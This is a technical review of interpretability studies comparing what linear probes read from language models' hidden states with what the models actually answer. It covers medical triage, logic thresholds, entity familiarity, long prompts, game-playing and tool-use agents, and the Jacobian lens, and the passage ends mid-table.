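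### Missed hazards in medical messages

The gap is much larger in the triage study by Basu and colleagues, where a probe had an AUROC of 98.2% but the model, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged 45.1% of the hazards. Qwen also wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases. The table shows what each of the four attempted corrections fixed and broke.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
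| Concept steering | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Concept steering, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Concept steering used another model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computations through 33,732 named medical concepts that a researcher can set by hand. The result in the table came from switching off the 20 concepts most associated with each hazard. This should have made the model miss more hazards, but it corrected some of the misses, and switching off random concepts corrected even more. Nearly all the concepts had activations close to zero, so they probably had little influence on Steerling's answers.

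For the second method, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 of Qwen and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set the top 20 to their average level in correctly detected cases, then to twice that level. No answer changed from a miss to a detection or the reverse. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, which is possible. But the method also replaced the hidden state with the autoencoder's approximate copy, and that alone would normally change at least a few answers, so a result of exactly zero is a reason to check that the edit reached the model.

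The last two methods are nearly the same. Both add the difference between the average hidden states for detected and missed hazards, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. At strength 1, the separator vector did no better than a random direction, which corrected 7 cases and lost 7. At strength 5, the vector gained 10 cases overall while a random direction lost 6, so some of the vector's effect was specific to its direction. The team ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10, where the vector did best.

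Even the best result is hard to interpret because the researchers tested the vector on the same hazards they used to build it. Their counts also leave out the harmless cases, so a vector that made the model flag every patient would appear to correct all 79 misses without causing any new errors.

### Why the 53-point gap is not a measured loss

The headline figure of 53 percentage points is the probe's AUROC minus the model's sensitivity, the share of hazards it flagged. Unlike AUROC, sensitivity depends on the threshold at which the model raises an alarm.

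Suppose a model gives urgency scores of 9, 8, 6 and 5 to four patients with hazards, and 4, 3, 2 and 1 to four patients without. Every patient with a hazard scores higher than every patient without one, so the AUROC is 100%. If the model flags only scores above 7, it catches two of the four hazards, so its sensitivity is 50%. The two figures differ by 50 points even though both are calculated from the same scores and no information has been lost. Lowering the threshold to 4.5 would catch every hazard with no false alarms.

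Now suppose the third hazard gets an output score of 1.5 instead of 6. It outranks only one of the four harmless cases, so the output scores rank 13 of the 16 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 81%. If a probe on the hidden states still ranks all 16 correctly, the 19-point difference is evidence that information is lost between the hidden states and the output, because both figures are AUROCs for the same patients.

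In the triage study, the size of the gap changes with the comparison.

| Comparison | Probe | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC against sensitivity | 98.2% | 45.1% | 53.1 points |
| The same, with a better reading of the replies | 98.2% | 72.9% | 25.3 points |
| Accuracy against accuracy | 96.3% | 70.3% | 26.0 points |

The second row corrects for a flaw in the scoring. The study used a program that searched replies for phrases such as "call your doctor". But the prompt presented the patient's message as shared by a care coordinator, so the model often gave its advice in the third person, as in "contact the patient's healthcare provider". The program didn't count these replies. With a refined program, Basu and colleagues found that Qwen had flagged 105 hazards, leaving 39 misses instead of 79. The separator vector may therefore partly distinguish two ways of phrasing the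 same advice.

Comparing accuracies puts the probe and the model on the same scale, but the probe still had the advantage of training on labelled cases. Most of the hazards came from physicians, and most of the harmless cases came from real messages. A classifier that recognised only the source of each text would be right in 320 of 400 cases (80%), making it more accurate than Qwen.

The probe's results at different depths support the same conclusion. Its AUROC was already 96.4% at layer 0, before the network had done much processing, and rose by only 1.8 points to its peak at layer 23. The words of the message were apparently almost enough to separate the two groups. Qwen may still have encoded which patients were in danger, but the probe's score is little evidence either way.

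A fairer test would give the model a graded score too, such as how much more probable it makes "urgent" than "routine", and compute both AUROCs on the same cases. Researchers could instead compare detection rates, with the probe's threshold set so that it raises as many false alarms as the model does. They should also use the labelled cases to improve the model's answers, at least by setting a threshold for its score, and take the hazardous and harmless cases from the same source.

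*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which studies questions about cause and effect, meets some of these conditions. It measures how much more accurate the probe is than the model's yes-or-no answers on the same questions. The probe must also reverse its answer on a nearly identical question with the opposite answer, while control directions must stay at chance. But a model that answers "yes" too often would still show a gap, even if its output scores ranked every question whose correct answer is "yes" above every question whose correct answer is "no".

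### An answer lost to a threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli measured how much of the gap between what a model encodes and what it answers can be explained by a bad decision threshold (*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, 2026). They gave small models 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from a set of premises. Half were valid, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by one edit. Qwen3 0.6B answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on the model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

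The researchers then looked at the model's own output scores. For each question they computed the margin

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

where $z$ is the score that the network gives to each word just before it answers. The margin had an AUROC of 0.887, so most of the information had reached the output. But every margin was above zero, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. The model leaned so strongly towards "YES" that the evidence in a particular question could never change its answer.

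Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new threshold, about 2.93, on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one. Repeating this for every structure gave an accuracy of 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The examples moved the average margin close to zero, left the ranking of the questions largely unchanged and raised accuracy to 81.4%.

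Changing the threshold can't recover information that the output scores no longer contain. In this model, the probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than the margin's, and this difference is the better estimate of how much information was lost before the output. The difference was 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version. Comparing the two AUROCs also helps identify the cause when a model's answers are no better than chance.

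| Probe on the hidden states | Model's output scores | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | Informative | The threshold is in the wrong place |
| Informative | Close to chance | The information does not reach the output |
| Close to chance | Close to chance | The information is missing, or a linear probe can't read it |

The last row fits the results when Qwen3 0.6B had to track an ant through four to six moves on a grid. The model again answered "YES" to everything, but here the probe reached only 0.581 and the margin 0.538. On paths of two or three moves, which the model could partly follow, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin 0.587.

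Villuri and colleagues also tested how much of their logic probe's performance came from false conclusions that sounded wrong on their own. Without the premises, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the model could read them. When the false conclusion used the same words as the true one with the roles swapped, removing the premises cut the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592. The model had therefore combined the premises with the conclusion in those cases, although wording accounts for much of the overall score.

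With a bad threshold, the signal reaches the output but is outweighed by a bias that is the same for every question. This may explain part of the gap that Park and colleagues found. They tried 32 prompt formats and kept the one that produced the most balanced choices, so a habit of picking the first option can't explain much of the gap. But choosing the format this way wouldn't remove a constant bias against "undetermined". The experiment was limited, however, to synthetic logic questions and models with at most 8 billion parameters.

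A probe used to raise alarms about patients needs a threshold, and the best threshold can depend on the style of the text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that separate correct medical statements from wrong ones. For Llama 3 8B, the best threshold was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial speech. A hospital that chose its threshold using textbook prose could miss most errors in one style and flag nearly everything in another, even if the probe ranked the statements equally well in both.

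### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

When a model's weights do not contain a fact, the correct answer is to say so. This requires information about the model's own knowledge, which can also be present without determining the output. For example, Galeone and colleagues' probe perfectly separated real things from invented ones in Gemma 2 2B, yet the model made up answers about most of the invented ones.

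Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the features behind this distinction in Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each sparse autoencoder feature, they compared how often it was active on the two groups:

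$$s_{\text{unknown}} = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of entities in a group that activate the feature. They then ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types and chose the top one, so that it had to work for songs as well as players. The best features were in the middle layers. One responded to the invented title "20 Angry Men" and another to the real film "12 Angry Men".

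These features affect whether the model answers. When the researchers amplified the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities and stopped saying where LeBron James was born. Amplifying the known-entity feature made it invent a birth date for a player who doesn't exist. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often.

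The effect works partly through attention. Certain heads in later layers retrieve facts from the position of the entity's name, and they attend to that position less when the name is unfamiliar. Amplifying the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the name was famous. The feature may therefore prevent recall as well as make admissions of ignorance more likely.

Galeone and colleagues had amplified a feature for unfamiliar names in the same model without increasing refusals. The two teams may have chosen different features, but the results could also differ because of how strongly and at which tokens each team intervened. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state, at the end of the name and at the template tokens after the question. This shows that the direction can control the answer when amplified that much, but the signal may be too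 weak to do so in ordinary use.

The same information only weakly affects what Gemma reports about itself. When the researchers asked whether it was sure that it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. In the older Gemma 2B, they found a feature that responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain things. On questions that the model answered rather than refused, the feature's activation just before the answer predicted whether the answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 73.2%.

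A feature can predict errors without reflecting what the model knows, because some questions are hard for every model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) proposes checking for this by training the same kind of probe on a second model's hidden states for the same questions. Whatever the second probe can predict comes from the questions rather than from information private to the first model.

#### A familiar name and an invented paper

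The researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's late refusal also asked it which sport is played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. It replied that it could not find a record of him. Its "can't answer" features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "basketball". When the researchers activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named a sport at random.

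They then asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and inhibited the features for admitting ignorance. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without intervention, when asked about a less famous researcher.

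The model apparently could not name one of Karpathy's papers with confidence and invented an answer because his name was familiar. It therefore had no correct answer to withhold. The familiarity signal did affect the decision to answer, but it did not indicate whether the model could recall a paper. A model that used its information perfectly would still make this mistake unless it also represented whether it could recall the particular fact.

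The explanation is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked were strong compared with the features' normal activity.

### Evidence in a long prompt

An early claim that models hold answers they don't give came from a study of long prompts. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 100 random key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. In a second task, the models had to answer a question from one of 30 documents. A probe on the last token predicted the position of the relevant pair or document in the prompt. In the key task, some layer always gave almost perfect predictions, even when the model answered wrongly. The researchers called this "know but don't tell".

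Lu and colleagues also found that items in the middle of the prompt became readable in later layers, and that answers were less accurate when this happened late. This resembles the late appearance of bridge entities in two-hop questions. But the probe had to pick one position out of 100, while the model had to reproduce a long random string. They acknowledge that a model might locate an item and still be unable to quote from it.

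Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted thousands of irrelevant tokens between the evidence in a problem and the question, and asked models to recite the evidence word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the evidence exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with short prompts.

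Accuracy also fell when the inserted text was only blank space, so distraction is not the main cause. It fell by a similar amount when the researchers blocked attention to the inserted tokens, so that the model saw only the evidence and the question, still far apart. The distance itself seems to impair the computation. This failure is harder to describe as information that never reaches the decision, since the model could attend to all the evidence. Asking GPT-4o to recite the evidence and then answer from a short prompt raised its accuracy by up to 4% on a separate benchmark.

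Models differ greatly in this respect. With up to 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 percentage points on each of the four tasks, while Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on one of them. In *MMLongCite* (2025), a benchmark of long prompts with images, Gemini 3 Pro almost always found the relevant item, at every depth and length. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B often attended to the right evidence but still failed to cite it correctly.

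There is also more direct evidence that a correct value can reach the last layer without being given as the answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick the right value from about 50 candidates. When it picked a wrong one, a probe on the final layer recovered the right value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. Testing only the errors excludes questions that the model could answer anyway, though the probe still learned from labelled examples.

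Systems that search for their own evidence often fail mainly because they don't find it. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) found that three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters failed to locate the evidence in at most 1.5% of cases when they received the full text, but in 22.5% to 26.0% when a search step chose the passages. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) likewise attributes most errors in five of six search agents to evidence they never found.

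*MemTrace* (2026), which tests systems that store past conversations, reports the opposite balance. Out of 300 questions, the search missed the right conversation for 21. For another 220, it found the right conversation but the system still failed to answer. Some of those 220 failures may also be cases of missing information, because a system can retrieve the right conversation without retrieving the relevant sentence.

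## Agents whose choices do not follow their estimates

A model acting as an agent over several steps has to estimate its situation and then choose a move that suits that situation. A bad move can come from a wrong estimate or from a choice that doesn't fit a correct one. Researchers call the estimate a belief, a term from game theory for the probabilities an agent assigns to things it can't observe directly, such as an opponent's cards.

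### The belief–action gap

Suppose a goalkeeper knows that a certain player shoots 70% of penalties to the left. Diving left stops 60% of the shots that go left, diving right stops 80% of those that go right, and diving the wrong way stops nothing. The expected saves per shot are

$$\text{left: } 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42, \qquad \text{right: } 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$$

The best reply to this belief is to dive left. A keeper who dives right has a correct belief but makes 0.18 fewer saves per shot, and this loss is the belief–action gap. If the keeper had wrongly believed that only 30% of shots go left, diving right would have been the best reply, so the gap would be zero and the error would be in the belief.

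Okcu and colleagues define the gap for any agent. In slightly simplified notation, let $q(s)$ be the probability that the agent gives to state $s$, and $u(s,a)$ the value of action $a$ in that state. The gap for the chosen action $a$ is

$$R = \max_{a'} \sum_s q(s)\,u(s,a') - \sum_s q(s)\,u(s,a)$$

They separate this from the loss due to uncertainty, which even a perfect decision-maker would suffer:

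$$I = \sum_s q(s)\,\max_{a'} u(s,a') - \max_{a'} \sum_s q(s)\,u(s,a')$$

A keeper who always knew where the shot was going would save 0.66 shots on average, so $I = 0.66 - 0.42 = 0.24$. The total regret is $R + I = 0.42$. All these figures depend on $u$, which describes the agent's goal, and a language model's goal is much less obvious than a goalkeeper's.

### Playing against a hidden strategy

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured the steps from observation to belief and from belief to action in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round, and their points depend on both choices. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from earlier rounds. The other games were a form of poker and The Chameleon, a party game in which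 one player doesn't know the secret word and the others try to identify that player.

The researchers measured beliefs in two ways. They trained linear probes to predict the hidden quantity, such as the opponent's strategy, from the hidden state just before the model moved, and they asked the model to state the same quantity in words. The probes were more accurate than the stated beliefs in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary probe.

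The models were worse at forming beliefs from their observations when they had to combine more information. More than 75% of the time, the larger models' internal beliefs correctly identified which of two described opponents they were facing. When each opponent's strategy also depended on the type of round, accuracy fell below 65%.

Beliefs also became less responsive to the opponent's moves as the game went on. If one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%, each A should multiply the odds in favour of the first type by $0.28/0.63 \approx 0.44$. Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little later.

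#### How much each step costs

To measure the loss at each step, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what the models would have earned in the A-or-B game by playing the best reply to their internal beliefs. Llama's own play closed 34.4% of the gap between random choice and the best reply to the opponent's true strategy. Best replies to its internal beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the remaining 65.6 points. Llama therefore lost about 63 points by not playing the best reply to its beliefs and about 2.5 because those beliefs were inaccurate.

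However, much of that larger loss has little to do with beliefs. The researchers drew the payoffs from a uniform distribution, so in half of the games one action pays more whatever the opponent does. A player could ignore the opponent and choose the action with the higher average payoff. This rule closes about 87% of the distance if the opponent's probability of playing A is also uniform, as in the paper's main set-up for this game.

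| How the player chooses | Share of the distance closed |
|---|---|
| At random | 0% |
| As Llama 3.1 70B did | 34.4% |
| Higher average payoff, ignoring the opponent | about 87% |
| Best reply to Llama's internal belief | about 97.5% |
| Best reply to the true strategy | 100% |

Llama could therefore have recovered about four fifths of its lost points without any belief about the opponent. This suggests it was bad at comparing the payoffs in its prompt. A fairer test of whether a model acts on its beliefs would use only games in which the best reply depends on what the opponent does.

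Sobotka and colleagues also report that best replies to the models' internal beliefs would have yielded higher payoffs than the models' own play in about 95% of games. But they calculated the payoff of a model's play as an average weighted by its action probabilities, so a model that chose the best action with 99% probability would still fall short every time. The average loss is more informative, and it remained when the researchers counted only each model's most likely action.

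Part of the loss came from a preference for the letter A. The model often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best reply to its internal belief, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was the best reply. When the researchers swapped the labels, the model still preferred A. This resembles the constant bias of the small model that answered "YES" to every logic question.

Newer models do better in simple games. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model from March 2026, would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games if it had played the best reply to its own stated beliefs. The figure rose to 28.1% in three-action games.

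#### Does the probe read the belief that guides the action?

Sobotka and colleagues also steered the models towards different beliefs about the opponent. In the A-or-B game, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. However, the probe may read only part of a richer belief that guides the action. The steering would then be weak because the researchers had changed the wrong thing, and the model might be acting consistently on its real belief.

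They reply that this would still be a belief–action gap. An accurate estimate is present just before the choice, in a form that later components can easily read, so a model that doesn't use it fails to turn available information into good actions. They add that the payoff comparison involves no steering, and that the same gap appears with stated beliefs, which don't depend on a probe.

The reply succeeds if the gap means only that the model could have scored higher with the information it held. The reply doesn't show that the model formed a belief and then failed to act on it. For the opponent's strategy, a linear predictor trained directly on the moves and payoffs in the prompt did almost as well as the probe, so the probe may have done some of the counting itself. This concern doesn't apply to the other quantities the researchers tested in this game.

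Using the belief also takes more than reading it. If $p$ is the probability that the opponent plays A, and $u_{AB}$ is the model's payoff when it plays A and the opponent plays B, then A is the better choice when

$$p\,(u_{AA} - u_{BA}) + (1-p)\,(u_{AB} - u_{BB}) > 0$$

The model has to get four payoffs from the prompt and multiply their differences by its estimate. It may hold all the information it needs and still be unable to do this arithmetic before it answers.

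Good choices don't always depend on the belief that a probe measures, either. In one version of the game, Llama had to work out the opponent's type from two possible sets of payoffs. The type was harder to decode than in the easier versions, yet Llama chose the best reply 94% of the time. It may have based its choice directly on the payoffs and the opponent's past moves.

### An agent in a grid world

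Okcu and colleagues studied gpt-oss 20B in a small grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid at every step. The researchers trained probes to read the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They estimated $u$ by looking for the values that best explained the model's choices. They then compared the moves it made after reasoning in writing with those it made when forced to answer at once.

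| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap, $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Loss from uncertainty, $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret, $R + I$ | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After the model reasoned, its moves matched its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less precise. On states outside their training data, the probes identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not improve consistency simply by giving the model a more precise representation of the grid.

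A blurrier readout can shrink $R$ by itself, though. If a probe on the goalkeeper had read 57% instead of 70%, the two dives would have looked equally good, and the same dive to the right would have shown almost no gap. Blurring tends to move loss from $R$ to $I$ and change their total less. On the states new to the probes, $R$ fell from 0.316 to 0.199, but total regret fell only from 0.700 to 0.670, so much of the apparent improvement there may come from the readout. The blur also doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost information about its position, which was still available in the prompt.

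The values in $u$ are uncertain too. They predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so a change in $R$ may partly reflect a change in the values.

Okcu and colleagues got more direct evidence by asking the model about the grid. In three cases where it walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. The researchers selected these cases because the model had failed, and they asked the questions in separate runs, so the model may not have retrieved the fact when it moved.

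As the model reasoned, its preferred move switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times. In 66 of these cases, all six of its answers about nearby walls, the key and the door stayed correct. But choosing a good move also requires planning a route, which those questions did not test.

#### Changing the text and changing the activations

The model's written reasoning strongly affected its choice. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying its second-choice move was correct, the model always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. When that probability was 0.95 or above, it still switched 62.5% of the time. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed its preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

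Editing the hidden states had much less effect. A probe on the hidden states of the last 12 reasoning tokens predicted how decided the model was, with a correlation of 0.77. But steering those states towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing the states of all 12 tokens with those from another run produced the other run's move in 20.8% of cases.

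The probe predicted how strongly the model preferred its move, not the move itself, so an edit could fail to redirect the model even if the model used the signal that the probe read. The model could also still attend to the earlier reasoning, which remained in the text. Okcu and colleagues therefore conclude only that their edits did not reliably control the move, and leave open whether the model uses the information.

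### Deciding when to use a tool

An agent also has to judge its own abilities, for example when it decides whether to use a calculator. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models had a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for the questions in TruthfulQA. A tool counted as needed if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it.

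The models' decisions did not match this need on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of TruthfulQA questions. In arithmetic, Qwen3 8B made unneeded calls on 38.2% of problems and missed needed ones on 3.5%, while Llama 3.2 3B more often missed needed calls (39.0%) than made unneeded ones (15.0%).

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed the tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. When a model chose wrongly, the first probe's prediction was usually correct. They therefore attribute most of the errors to the step between recognising the need and acting on it.

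This split depends partly on how common each kind of error is. A probe that always output "no tool needed" would place 92% of Qwen3 8B's arithmetic errors at the second step, because nearly all of them were unneeded calls. The same probe would place only 22% of Llama 3.1 8B's there, so Llama's result depends more on what the real probe detected.

The probe could also be detecting problem difficulty, since harder sums tend to be longer. When Cheng and colleagues asked the models directly whether they needed a tool, their answers correlated with the actual need at 0.23 at most.

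When the researchers used the probe's information to force or block tool calls on new questions, the decisions more closely matched the actual need. The last column below shows the error rate over all the questions for a model that never called a tool.

| Model and task | Errors before | Errors with the probe | Errors if it never called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
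| Qwen3 8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

Cheng and colleagues also corrected 66% to 100% of the wrong decisions by steering along the direction that predicted a tool call. They did not steer along the direction that predicted need, because no output directly shows the model's estimate of need. But checking whether such steering changes the model's tool calls would test whether that estimate affects the decision to call.

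#### When extra calls cost nothing

Counting an unneeded call as an error assumes that calls have a cost, and Cheng and colleagues describe none in their set-up. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a call costs $c$, and the tool always gives the right answer. A model that would be right with probability $p$ on its own should call the tool when

$$1 - c > p$$

If tool calls have no downside, a model should use the tool whenever it has any doubt, and most of Qwen3 8B's arithmetic errors would then be sensible caution.

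*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of saying in the prompt that tools are expensive. Qwen3 4B made fewer calls but skipped some that it needed. For each call saved per task, its accuracy fell by 17.3 percentage points on easy tasks and 42.4 points on hard ones. Llama 3.3 70B cut its calls with almost no loss of accuracy, so it may have made the extra calls more because the earlier prompt didn't say tools were expensive than because it failed to use information it had.

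Sun and colleagues used probes on the hidden states of six models to predict whether a task needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. They then began each reply with a sentence stating the probe's prediction. This removed 38% of tool calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

### A weak link, a different goal or the wrong standard

If a goalkeeper expects a shot to the left but dives right, the keeper may be failing to use that belief or avoiding a sore left shoulder, or we may have misjudged how many shots each dive stops. We can't tell which from a single choice, and the same problem arises in the studies of games, grids and tools.

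In the A-or-B game, the opponent's strategy is fixed, but the model is told that players may adapt their strategies. A model that expected the opponent to adapt might reasonably choose something other than the best reply to past moves. If fine-tuning had rewarded cooperation, the model might also give weight to the other player's points, which the prompt lists. Sobotka and colleagues found similar beliefs in models without such fine-tuning, but did not check whether those models acted on them more consistently.

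Okcu and colleagues inferred the goal from an agent's choices, which avoids imposing one from outside. But if an agent makes the same mistake consistently, this method can treat the mistake as a preference. With people, economists often use payments to make the goal clear. According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), paying them doesn't work for language models, because they can't receive the money and it is unclear whether they would care about it.

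Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed tests that don't require knowing the model's goal. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease, and separately asked them to choose an action. If the stated probability contains everything the model used to judge the patient's condition, the action should give no further clue about who is ill. The actions should also shift steadily as the probability rises. In their medical tasks, the actions revealed some information that the stated probabilities left out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

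Observing many choices can also help distinguish a weak link from a different goal. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 different questions to models about each case and inferred a single belief $z$ from the answers. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

A small $\beta$ means that the choice depends only weakly on the belief. A large $\beta$ with an unexpected $\alpha$ means that the model follows its belief but switches at a different point, as it would if it weighed the outcomes differently. For example, the goalkeeper should switch from right to left when the chance of a shot to the left passes 57%. A goalkeeper who reliably switches at 80% is still using the belief, but with a higher threshold.

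Smolin and Wilder applied this method to screening for kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf and predictions of social science experiments. In the most capable models, a belief inferred from some answers predicted the others well, ranking cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models' choices were much noisier, and their switching points did not always follow the instructions. A consistent switching point could still be mistaken, because a model could misunderstand the stakes in the same way every time.

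## Which representations the rest of a network can use

The failures described so far have separate explanations, such as a fact that appears too late or a harm signal that fades before the answer begins. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), offers a more general one. They argue that a language model has a small set of representations that many of its circuits can read. The model can put these representations into words, keep them active during another task, and reuse them in new ways. Most of its other representations serve narrower purposes. A probe might therefore easily read information that the model cannot use for the task at hand.

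The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised brain processes run in parallel without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processes. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something that plays the same role as this workspace in Claude models. They take no position on whether the models experience anything.

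### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a method for finding directions in a model's hidden states that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later.

1. Run the model on a text and take the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in each number of that state would change the final hidden states at the same position and all later ones. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian.
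3. Average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

4. To read a new hidden state, multiply it by the average matrix and apply the model's usual output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm rescales the vector, and the matrix $W_U$ gives each vocabulary token a score. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that this hidden state tends to make the model output.

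The averaging separates a direction's meaning from its effect in any one context. Suppose that strengthening a direction raises the score of "8" by 5 in only one context out of 100, where the question is about a spider's legs. The same change raises the score of "spider" by 1, but only in 40 of the 100 contexts. The average increases are 0.05 for "8" and 0.4 for "spider", so the lens associates the direction with "spider".

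Each token $w$ has its own vector $v_w$ at each layer, which is a row of $W_U J_\ell$. The J-space is the set of states that a few of these vectors can build:

$$\sum_{w \in S} c_w v_w, \qquad c_w \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

The researchers usually set $k$ to 25 or less. Without a limit, the vectors could combine into almost any hidden state, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions. With the limit, any hidden state is the sum of the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the hidden states.

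In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the researchers studied most, the lens shows mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, it often shows concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. After that, it mainly shows the next word. When the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

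### Swapping a concept in the middle of a computation

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider first. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors each hidden state contained and exchanged the two amounts:

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

The columns of $V$ are the two vectors, $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the two amounts, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. The rest of the hidden state stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

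On 50 such two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate concept for a randomly chosen alternative produced the alternative's answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer. This makes it less likely that the swaps work only because the "ant" vector contains some "6".

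The researchers also built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the hidden states from prompts that imply the concept and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and repeated the swaps on 90 questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
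|---|---|
| The lens vectors | 60% |
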